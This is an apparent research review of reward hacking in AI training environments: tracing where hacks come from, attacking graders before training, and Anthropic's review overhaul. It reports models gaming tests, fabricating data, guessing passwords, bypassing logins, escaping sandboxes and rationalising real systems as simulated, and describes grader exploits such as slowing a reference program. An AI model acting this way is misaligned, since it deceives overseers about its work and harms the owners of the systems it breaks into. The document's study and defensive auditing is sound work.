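Tracing special-casing would be harder at almost every step. OpenAI could count goblins by searching for a word, and most of them appeared under one product setting with its own reward. A line of code that returns 10 looks like any other, and it's a hack only if the program should have calculated the answer. Counting such lines requires a classifier that takes the task into account, and the classifier makes mistakes. Dozens of unrelated graders may also reward the same hack, so there may be no single reward to remove.

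### The search for biased reasoning

Anthropic had a much harder case to trace after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It attributed part of the problem to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept insisting that the internet it had reached was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic searched for the origin of this habit in its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series, and published the results in September 2026.

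No single word identifies biased reasoning, so Anthropic used language-model classifiers, which flagged training episodes where the model recognized a constraint, reasoned to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint.

| Model | Flagged early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
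| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The rates fell or stayed about the same, which Anthropic reasonably takes as a sign that its environments don't directly encourage the habit. But an overall average could hide an increase in a few environments, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking rates varied a lot from one environment to another.

The table is also a poor guide to how the finished models behave. Anthropic ran a separate set of simulated scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, even though Mythos 5 had the lower flagged rate at the end of training. Anthropic says it's unclear how closely the mild cases in training relate to the severe one in the incident.

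Exploitable graders clearly played some part in the mild cases. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't catch what it was about to do wrong. In another 15.5%, it guessed which answer was probably in the answer key and gave that instead of the one it had worked out. But these figures only describe what the model did in training, and Anthropic found no single root cause for what Mythos 5 did later.

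One rare variant looked more promising. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that the website or application was only simulated, which closely resembles its excuse during the incident. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried to complete them anyway by making up data, guessing large numbers of passwords or bypassing logins.

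The evidence that these tasks caused the behavior is mixed. Within the relevant families of tasks, the behavior fell from 0.65% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training, and such a decline is unlikely if the tasks were steadily rewarding it. Claude Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, yet did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios. The model was also right that these websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may bias its models toward assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, thousands of sound environments could have contributed along with the flawed ones.

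Retraining Mythos 5 without those tasks would test their effect directly, but it would be expensive. If the retrained model still made the same excuse, the tasks could still have contributed, because other environments might teach it too. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments where it saw this behavior. It also found that adding environments designed to teach appropriate limits reduced biased reasoning, but this doesn't show what caused the bias.

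### Estimating each attempt's influence

Researchers have also tried to trace habits through data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behavior. The most reliable way is to leave the data out and retrain, but Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, note that this became computationally impossible as models and datasets grew. Most methods therefore use a shortcut. A common one compares gradients, which describe how a piece of data would change the model's weights. If an attempt pushes the weights in the same direction as the unwanted habit does, researchers suspect it contributed to the habit.

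Attribution can work well on a fixed dataset. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model that refused certain harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The model had been trained on 378,341 pairs of responses, each marked to show which was better. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two responses in each pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the bad behavior.

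Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the better and worse labels in those pairs instead cut them by 78%. Computing the ranking cost about $30. Many of the pairs responsible for the harmful responses were mislabeled: the response marked as better complied with a harmful request, and the other refused.

This is strong evidence because Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model to check their answer. But they had advantages that a developer tracing a hack wouldn't have. The dataset was complete before training started and stayed the same when they retrained. The bad pairs were also direct examples of the behavior the model learned from them. And the method only had to find a group of pairs, about 8% of the dataset, that together caused much of the problem.

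Nautiyal tested whether attribution also works in reinforcement learning, using the BehaviorTrace tools. The test used a planted habit, so the right answer was known in advance. Nautiyal first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 10 examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up reply "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some attempts containing "QZXBT" earned a large bonus. A good attribution method should pick out those attempts.

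The bonus attempts did contribute to the habit. When Nautiyal removed them and retrained in a closely matched earlier setup, the habit became 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of randomly chosen attempts made no difference.

Nautiyal then had each method select as many attempts as had received the bonus and counted how many of those selected had received it. For comparison, one ranking ignored the habit and used only the size of each training step's gradient.

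| Run | Best method that looked for the habit | Gradient size alone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 42.2% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 39.6% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 38.5% | 8.6% |

Every method beat random guessing by a wide margin, but that doesn't show that attribution works, because gradient size alone did at least as well in two of the three runs. This is because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients. The methods had mostly found the steps where the model was learning something. Within those steps, they were no better than chance at finding the attempts that taught the habit.

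The same confusion would affect a search for a real hack. A hackable task where some attempts pass and others fail produces large updates, but so does a sound task of medium difficulty. A method that responds mainly to update size would flag both.

Nautiyal also tried to score individual attempts, but the results varied from run to run. A score of 0.5 means a method is no better than chance at ranking an attempt with the habit above one without it. After correcting for how natural each response was to the model, the method that looked for the habit scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and gradient size alone scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second model, without any retraining, the score of the method that looked for the habit fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A developer who ran the analysis only once could easily have flagged the wrong attempts.

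In all three runs, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens themselves did point in the direction of the habit, but this signal got lost when averaged over a whole response. Nautiyal suggests scoring short passages instead of whole attempts. This might help with a special case that takes up one line of a long patch, but nobody knows yet whether it works for a habit without fixed wording.

The experiment used one small model and one artificial habit, so better methods or larger models may give better results. But it was an easy case in some ways, because the habit was a unique string and the attempts that reinforced it all came from a short, known period. Nautiyal cites work on sycophancy in which the influence was spread so widely over the training data that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the dataset.

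Attribution scores may still be useful for filtering attempts during training. Shu and colleagues compare each attempt's gradient with that of a set of good example solutions, and drop attempts whose gradients point the opposite way before they can affect the model. In their tests on math, physics and social reasoning, this improved accuracy and reduced unfaithful reasoning. But it doesn't explain where an existing habit came from.

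Another option is to have software read the attempts and suggest what changed. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for a model learning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Their tools found a surprising reward hack and some bugs in the environment. But of 14 explanations that a language model wrote from summaries of the games, only three helped an automated judge tell early attempts from late ones. In user studies, most of the model-written explanations were also of little use to people. All of the games came from a single environment, so Yan and colleagues did not have to work out which environment was responsible.

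## Testing graders before training begins

Finding a hackable task before training is much easier than tracing a learned hack back to it afterward. A developer can run any number of solutions through a grader and see which ones pass, without affecting any model. Published audits follow roughly the same steps. Auditors run solutions whose correct score is known, have a model attack the grader, and check whether the attacks that pass are in fact incorrect solutions. They then decide whether to keep, fix or drop each task.

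### Running answers with known scores

An audit can start by running the grader on the reference solution, which should pass, and on an empty solution, which should fail. Neither run needs an attacker. If the empty solution passes, the task rewards doing nothing. If the reference solution fails, something is usually wrong with the setup. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of a widely used coding benchmark, where one reference solution failed because a test data file had lost its original line endings.

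These runs catch broken tasks but few hackable ones. In the repaired benchmark, the reference solution passes and the empty solution fails on all 642 tasks, yet Rajan still found hacks on 23 of the 100 tasks sampled.

The next step is to submit answers that are obviously wrong, such as the same output for every input. This would have exposed the *Avalon-M1* interpreter environment, where printing "error" every time earned three quarters of the best honest score. Rajan used a more systematic version on Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results. This method, called grader mutation, damages the reference solution's output in known ways, for example by scaling it, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting it short.

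Rajan ran 780 damaged outputs through the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One passed a map of a physical property after Rajan had multiplied every value by 1.34. Rajan's quick attacks with a model had failed on all five, and a longer attack by an AI agent failed on the four it finished. Attackers look for shortcuts, so they can easily miss a tolerance that is too wide. Damaging outputs this way needs no AI model, so it's probably worth doing on any task with numerical output.

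### Attacking the grader

Rajan's main audit covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They are the first 50 in the dataset, all from Astropy or Django, minus one whose reference solution failed. Rajan gave the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, the bug report, the failing tests that the fix had to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and warned it not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the 127 patches that it rated at least 7 out of 10. Of these, 25 passed, on 14 tasks. The model calls cost $1.43.

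In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave their attackers more freedom but less information. Three models worked as agents on tasks in a computer terminal, with instructions to find a shortcut, and couldn't see the grader. Their view was close to what a model can see during training, but an attacker with this view can miss flaws that a longer search would find.

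One example comes from KernelBench, where models write fast GPU programs that are scored by their speed relative to a reference program. An attacker that had read the grader's code slowed the reference program down instead, earning a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick, although in principle a model could. A training run makes far more attempts than an audit can, so showing the attacker the grader's code seems like a sensible way to compensate.

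BenchJack, an automated auditor that Wang and colleagues built, attacks the harness as well as the tests. It first maps every place where the grader reads or runs something the model can change. Then it checks the code against a list of known flaws, partly with simple searches for commands such as `eval()`, which runs text as code. Finally, it builds a working exploit, which must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a model.

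Rajan's attacker tried to fool each task's own tests, while BenchJack's most successful exploits used flaws that many tasks share. A developer needs to run both kinds of attack, because a task can have weak tests or a harness that the model controls, and an attack aimed at one flaw can miss the other.

### Checking that a passing attack is wrong

A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task instead. In the audit by Zhong and colleagues, a language-model judge classified about a quarter of the 4,848 passing attempts as legitimate solutions. Counting these as hacks would make sound graders look exploitable.

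Rajan checks each passing patch in two stages. The first discards patches whose text matches the reference solution, ignoring spacing and comments, which removed five of the 25. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the ones that the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the reference solution, to exclude inputs whose results vary from run to run, and then once on each patch. A patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the reference solution's on any remaining input.

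The Django task shows why this is necessary. Besides the patch that returns "memoryview", the attacker found two others that pass the tests. One decodes the data as text and encodes it again, which works for the word "memoryview" but crashes on most images, because their bytes aren't valid text. The other is a correct fix. It converts the memoryview to bytes with a different command from the reference solution but behaves exactly like it, which can only be established by running the two side by side or reading the patch carefully.

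Of the 20 patches that reached the second stage, 18 behaved differently from the reference solution. These 18 came from 11 of the 49 tasks, so 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. In the other three tasks with passing patches, only the correct fix had passed, and including them would have raised the rate to 28.6%. A person had read the 20 patches before the scripts ran and reached the same verdict on every one.

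False exploits became much more common when the attacker couldn't see an excerpt of the reference solution. Rajan repeated the audit with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without the excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it had the excerpt. The attacker often described these patches as real fixes, and named one "Copy right matrix (minimal true fix)".

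If a bug has a one-line fix, that line is often the easiest way to pass the tests, so an attacker may write it by accident. The attacker may also have memorized the fix. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2 could reproduce the fix for one of the Django tasks in Rajan's sample after reading a short piece of the task's description. Memorization should matter less for new, private tasks, but an attacker could still write a short fix by accident.

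The reference solution isn't a perfect standard either, because a real fix includes choices that nobody asked for, and a patch that makes different choices can be just as good. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reviewed patches differing from the reference solution and could confirm only 28.6% of them as incorrect. The paper's own auditing system writes each new test from the task's instruction and uses the reference solution only to check that the test is sound. Another model then rejects tests of anything the instruction didn't request.

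Rajan deals with this by also reporting stricter counts. The hackable share falls from 22.4% to 8.2% if a patch must fail on an input described in the bug report, and to 16.3% if a person must consider the patch a hack. The 16.3% figure may be the best guide to hacks that look deliberate.

Comparing behavior can't detect leaked answers, because a copied fix behaves exactly like the original. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Detecting such leaks requires checking how the model got its answer, or blocking the source and rerunning the task.

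### Keep, fix or drop

Rajan combines four measurements into a score between 0 and 1 for each task:

score = 0.35V + 0.30(1 − H) + 0.20F + 0.15D

V measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and H is the share of attacks that pass. F measures how often a language-model judge agrees with the result of running the code, and D measures how useful the task is for training different models. A task that scores above 0.70 stays as it is, a task from 0.40 to 0.70 goes to repair, and anything lower is dropped. Of the 50 sampled tasks, 38 scored above 0.70, 11 scored from 0.40 to 0.70, and one scored below 0.40.

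This formula is too forgiving for choosing training tasks. If a third of the attacks on a task pass, the task's score drops by only 0.10, which good marks elsewhere can easily offset. In Rajan's counts, only eight of the 11 hackable tasks went to repair and at most one was dropped, so at least two were left unchanged. Three tasks also went to repair because of "exploits" that were really correct fixes. Rajan uses the score only to select tasks for repair and describes the weights as a fixed prior, not fitted to data. For a training suite, it would be safer to fix or drop every task with a confirmed hack, whatever its other qualities.

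Whether to fix or drop a task depends on where the fault is. For Dan and colleagues' benchmark, 23 engineers reviewed 200 tasks that AI audits had flagged. After their work and a final review, 68 tasks were kept with repairs, 43 were kept unchanged and 89 were discarded. When an instruction omitted a requirement, the engineers could usually add it. But they had decided not to write new tests, so 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient tests were discarded. In one of these, the tests for a new cache covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

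Dropping a task makes sense if the developer has plenty of similar ones. Writing better tests is more tempting when the task cost $2,000, but tests written by a model are often faulty too.

### How the rate depends on the attacker

Rajan ran the stronger attacker three times on the same 49 tasks, both with and without the excerpt of the reference solution. The table gives averages for those runs.

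| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with excerpt | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same throughout, so all the variation comes from the attacker and what it knew. A developer told that "22% of these tasks are hackable" should ask which model attacked them, what it could see and how many times it tried. A model in training doesn't get an excerpt of the reference solution, so 32.0% is probably the most relevant of the three rates for a model about as capable as Sonnet 5.5.

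The sample is also small, and its 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories. Even if they were a random sample, finding 11 hackable tasks would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%. Rajan also tried R2E-Gym, an open training collection, but only 16 tasks gave usable results, and between two and four of them were hackable. A single family of models wrote both the attacks and the scripts that checked them, and nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

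In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the same dependence with longer attacks by agents. Three models attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks before any repairs. The table shows the share of tasks that each model hacked at least once.

| Attacker | No help | Told about published exploits | Shown the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
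| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

An unaided audit with Gemini 3.1 Pro would have found no hack on almost two thirds of these tasks, yet the same model hacked nearly all of them after reading the grader's code. Such differences between attackers are more informative than any single percentage. All 102 tasks came with verified solutions and could be solved by a weaker model, so the percentages may not hold for Terminal-Bench as a whole.

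The share of tasks found to be hackable depends on how researchers count, even when the attacks are the same. In June 2026 Zhong and colleagues reported that 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks (16%) were hackable, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In October Zeng and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, reported 409 of 1,860 (22%), including 47 of those 89. Both papers describe the same three attacking models and the same 3,632 successful hacks, so the increase probably comes from how the researchers handled tasks that appear in more than one collection, not from new attacks.

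These two audits also rely on a language-model judge to identify which passing attempts were hacks. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments where the judge reported a hack and found no false alarms. This suggests that the reported hacks are real, but it doesn't measure how many others the judge mislabeled as honest solutions. In tests by Deshpande and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 63% at detecting hacks when given several attempts to compare, and 45% when given one at a time. Those hacks were deliberately subtle, though, and newer models probably do better.

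Rajan also attacked four newer benchmarks with Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet generally got one attempt per task with only the information a model would normally have, and another with the tests visible. A hack counted only if it failed an extra test that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
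| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

These are minimum figures. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks had a passing patch that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong, so the true count for this attacker could be from 23 to 58. The Terminal-Bench 4.1 result looks far better than the rates Zeng and colleagues measured on earlier versions. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from better graders, because Zeng and colleagues' attackers had more attempts and worked as agents.

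### Audits that found the opposite error

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench mostly found tests that were too strict, though they are sometimes cited as evidence of weak tests. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

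Starting from failures is a good way to find graders that reject correct work, but a poor way to find hackable ones. If a grader accepts wrong solutions, models will tend to pass the task, so the task is less likely to appear in a sample of failures.

Rajan's data fits this. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 63.5% of the time on average, and the other tasks 25.7% of the time. Among tasks of the same difficulty, the gap was 28.6 percentage points. Most of the gap seems to arise because Sonnet 5.5 could hack only tasks that it could pass, and other models tend to pass those tasks too. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the submitted models were cheating.

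The same analysis shows the risk of using leaderboard scores to validate an audit. Rajan's original list of 14 hackable tasks showed a gap of 14.1 points, which seemed to support the list. After Rajan removed the three tasks whose "exploits" were correct fixes, the gap fell to 7.6 points, a size that is common for random lists of tasks.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for both errors. OpenAI reports that insufficient tests were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, while its AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Rajan's attacker then hacked 23% of the sampled tasks in the repaired version, even though the repair had discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests.

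Attacking the graders thus seems to find more flaws than reading them does, but the two methods use different standards. The reviewers were looking for tests that miss a significant part of the request, while a single strange patch is enough to make a task hackable. OpenAI's figures of 59.4% for Verified and 30% for Pro mostly count tasks where correct work fails, so neither estimates how many tasks are hackable.

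### Wrong solutions that tests had already rewarded

Rajan examined how often incorrect solutions pass when nobody tells the model to cheat, using the 5,016 passing SWE-smith solutions that had trained the open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of the 3,973 patches Rajan recovered, 280 matched the reference solution. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 repositories and compared its behavior with the reference solution's. The comparison gave a usable result for 873 patches.

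| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the reference on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different on a case the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Counting only the differences that the scripts found, 19.4% is an upper limit on wrong fixes of reported cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed all 169 of these patches. It judged 91 harmless, for example because they returned the same results in another order, and couldn't decide on 18. One wrong fix, in a program that recognizes programming languages, loaded only 400 of 589 language modules.

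The 6.9% is uncertain because no person labeled any of these cases. A second model reviewed the patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and flagged 32 more, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. A third reviewer checked 40 random cases and agreed with the first on 90% of them. All three reviewers were Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes. The 12 repositories also weren't a random sample of the collection's 123.

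Other training data had somewhat lower rates. In the solutions used to train an R2E-Gym model, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a case in the task description, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% wrong. For NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan confirmed wrong fixes in 2.3% of 384 rewarded attempts after a stricter review.

These rates are much lower than the share of hackable tasks, as expected, since most models usually try to solve the task. Even so, a few percent of the rewards in typical coding data go to incorrect solutions. Many of these solutions are ordinary mistakes, so the 6.9% does not measure deliberate hacking.

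Yao and colleagues found far more wrong solutions in benchmark results. Their system rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models on five benchmarks, which lowered the models' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. On DeepSWE, it rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches as wrong.

Most of that gap seems to come from the definition of "wrong". Yao and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it fails one valid test, while Rajan requires several models to agree that the failure matters. Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instruction. Two models then screened these, and both called 47 wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The two studies also used different models and attempts.

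Rajan's figure is a minimum and is probably too low, but the other may be too high, because a test for an obscure requirement could reject a patch that most programmers would accept. A developer choosing training tasks should probably lean toward the stricter standard, because training reinforces whatever behavior gets rewarded.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a model attacks a task 300 times and never finds a hack. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

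p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Testing would therefore probably catch a hack rate above about 1%, but could easily miss a lower one. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the upper bound on the hack rate. The last column below shows how many hacks would occur in 10,000 training rollouts if the true rate were at that bound.

| Attempts without a hack | Upper bound on hack rate | Hacks in 10,000 rollouts |
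|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | about 6,300 |
| 49 | 5.9% | about 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The true rate might be zero or just below the bound, and a clean audit can't show which. Zhong and colleagues stop attacking a task after three failures in a row, which is reasonable when attacks are expensive, but three failures prove very little. The attacker can also see earlier failures, so the attempts aren't independent and the formula doesn't strictly apply. The 49 failed attempts on the KernelBench task did not show that it was safe, since attackers who could read its grader hacked it.

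A 1% hack rate is enough to matter in training. If a model attempts a task in groups of 16, about 15% of the groups will contain at least one hack. If the task comes up five times, the chance of at least one hack is about 55%. On a hard task where the other 15 attempts fail, GRPO gives that hack an advantage of +3.87, which raises the hack rate above the one measured in the audit.

The cost of making 300 attempts per task depends on the attack. Rajan's single-request attacks cost about a cent per patch, so 300 would cost around $3.40, plus the compute to run the tests. Full agent attempts are closer to real training, but at $3.45 each, the upper estimate from Xiaomi's training run, 300 would cost about $1,000, which is more than the price of many tasks.

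A developer can save money by spreading attempts across tasks that share a harness. If 300 attempts on 300 different tasks never break the harness, that is decent evidence that it is hard to exploit. But each task's own tests have been attacked only once, and one failed attempt is compatible with a hack rate as high as 95%.

The bound also applies only to the attacker tested, with the same instructions and access. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training but differ in later training. On identical tasks, V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which was trained mainly with reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. An audit that used V3 would have badly underestimated the risk from R1-Zero.

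An attacker told to cheat will probably try more hacks than a model at the start of training, which makes the audit stricter. But training changes the model at every step and rewards any hack it finds, so a developer has to keep checking during the run. Using a stronger attacker from the start also helps. Sonnet 4 found no hack on 38 of Rajan's 49 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 hacked at least 24 of those 38 in its three runs with the excerpt.

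## Reviewing thousands of environments during a training programme

A developer with a few dozen environments can have someone check each one before training and again during the run. With thousands, and more arriving every week, the developer has to choose which ones people check. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic described how its system for making that choice fell behind.

### How Anthropic's review fell behind

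Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic has been building tools to monitor what models learn in training. These began as a handful of classifiers and grew, over several model generations, into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. The review only flagged environments, and a person then had to decide whether each one really had a fault. By spring 2026, hacks and misconfigurations were arriving faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them.

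Suppose automated review flags 50 new environments a week and reviewers can settle 40. The backlog grows by 10 a week, and a detector that found more flaws would make it grow faster unless reviewers were added. If new environments stop arriving for four weeks, the reviewers can clear 160 flags. When arrivals resume, the backlog starts growing again unless something else has changed.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, and rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. Anthropic asked environment owners to use the pause to test and fix their environments. It also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass review again before entering another training run.

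Re-certifying repaired environments is worthwhile because repairs can introduce new faults. *Avalon-M1* reports 23 environments that needed fixes because a grader blocked honest work or because the grader or an output limit hid results.

Besides hacking, another reason for the overhaul was that Anthropic had found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Several misconfigurations in the software that environments share had caused the problem, and a reviewer who looked at environments one at a time could easily have missed them.

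During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with exploitable graders was probably lower. Anthropic doesn't give the number of environments. It also doesn't say what share of the flawed ones it had bought, so the figure doesn't indicate whether vendors' environments are better or worse than its own.

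Comparing the 10% with the 78% of environments that needed fixes during *Avalon-M1*'s training doesn't show whose environments were in better shape, because the 78% covers a whole training run and includes fixes for crashes.

Some flawed environments also got past the new system. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Other flawed environments never triggered a flag. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its detectors more precise.

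It's hard to tell how much the overhaul helped. In simulated coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out about 60% of the time, and the later Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main cause of such differences, and believes that removing exploitable environments has helped its recent models. But Anthropic also changed its alignment training between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better environments.

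Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is still strengthening its training environments and is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is unclear how many of them will review environments.

### What happens to the flags

Anthropic's post doesn't report how often its detectors miss a flaw or raise a false alarm, but both rates matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a suite has 3,000 environments, 300 of them flawed, and that an automated detector flags 90% of the flawed environments and 5% of the sound ones. It would miss 30 flawed environments and wrongly flag 135 sound ones.

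| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Sound | 135 | 2,565 | 2,700 |
| Total | 405 | 2,595 | 3,000 |

This is a good detector, but a third of its flags are false alarms. If each flag takes two hours to check, reviewers spend 810 hours, about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person, including 270 hours on environments that have nothing wrong with them.

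The detector misses 30 flawed environments. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of its correct flags, another 27 flawed environments stay in training, and reviewer error accounts for nearly half of the 57 that remain.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as the suite improves. If repairs reduce the flawed share of environments from 10% to 1%, the same detector produces 27 correct flags and about 149 false ones, so roughly 85% of flags are wrong. A reviewer who has just seen six false alarms in a row may well pay less attention to the seventh flag. Anthropic doesn't explain why its reviewers dismissed correct flags, but this seems a plausible reason.

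One remedy is a second review. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes reviewing every rollout in the context of its task and giving every flagged one an independent second review. In the example above, a second review of only the dismissed flags would add 162 checks. It would catch about 24 of the 27 mistakes if the second reviewer were as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors. In practice, a subtle hack that fooled the first reviewer will often fool the second.

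The developer also has to decide whether to keep a flagged environment in training until it is reviewed. If it stays, the model may learn from a bad grader for weeks. Removing all 405 flagged environments shrinks the suite by 13.5% and temporarily excludes 135 sound ones, which seems a small loss in comparison.

Some developers discard the task instead of waiting. Reflection, an AI company that releases open models, started with several million tasks for its model Beam and kept nearly one million after filtering for difficulty and quality. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one stage of its filter for software engineering tasks made three separate model calls for each of three criteria, and rejected the task if any call returned a valid negative verdict. If each of the nine calls wrongly rejected 5% of sound tasks and the errors were independent, this stage would discard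 37% of sound tasks.

Discarding flagged tasks may be fine when tasks are plentiful and software can generate more. It makes much less sense for a $300,000 copy of Slack, because paying someone to investigate the flag costs far less than replacing the environment.

Missing an exploitable grader is more worrying than wrongly flagging a sound one, because later tests of the model may not reveal the mistake. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments. The model attacked outside systems in simulations, but the researchers found it very hard to tell from normal behavioral evaluations that anything was wrong.

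### Auditing the rollouts every few days

General Reasoning had only 147 environments to monitor. *Avalon-M1* describes an audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, or attempts, from the training run. For each session, the auditors extracted every tool result, error and reward, along with the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check on these records.

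**Run-wide invariants** are conditions that should hold in every session, whatever the task. A session should have only one final result, the environment should accept nothing after it, and the reward should be a finite number. A reviewer can recognize a violation as a bug without understanding the task. Some of these bugs also help a model cheat, for example by letting it submit again after its final result and get extra tries at the grader. An infinite or undefined reward can spoil a whole GRPO group, because it makes the group's mean infinite or undefined too.

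**Health rates** measure how many sessions an environment loses to crashes and other infrastructure failures. General Reasoning fixed failures that killed sessions in 49 environments. As with Auriel W's 5% rule, a healthy rate does not show that the grader is sound.

**Signatures** are suspicious patterns in the commands a model runs and the output it gets back. The auditors searched for attempts to read the grader's files, git commands that reached past the task's starting point, downloads from code-hosting sites, scripts that walked through an environment's tests, and feedback that looked like a reference answer. These searches need little enough compute to run on 100,000 sessions, but they find only the patterns someone thought to look for. Agents also probed the sandbox in 25 environments. Some killed the process that executed their commands, which ended their session, so this behavior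 could first show up as an unexplained crash.

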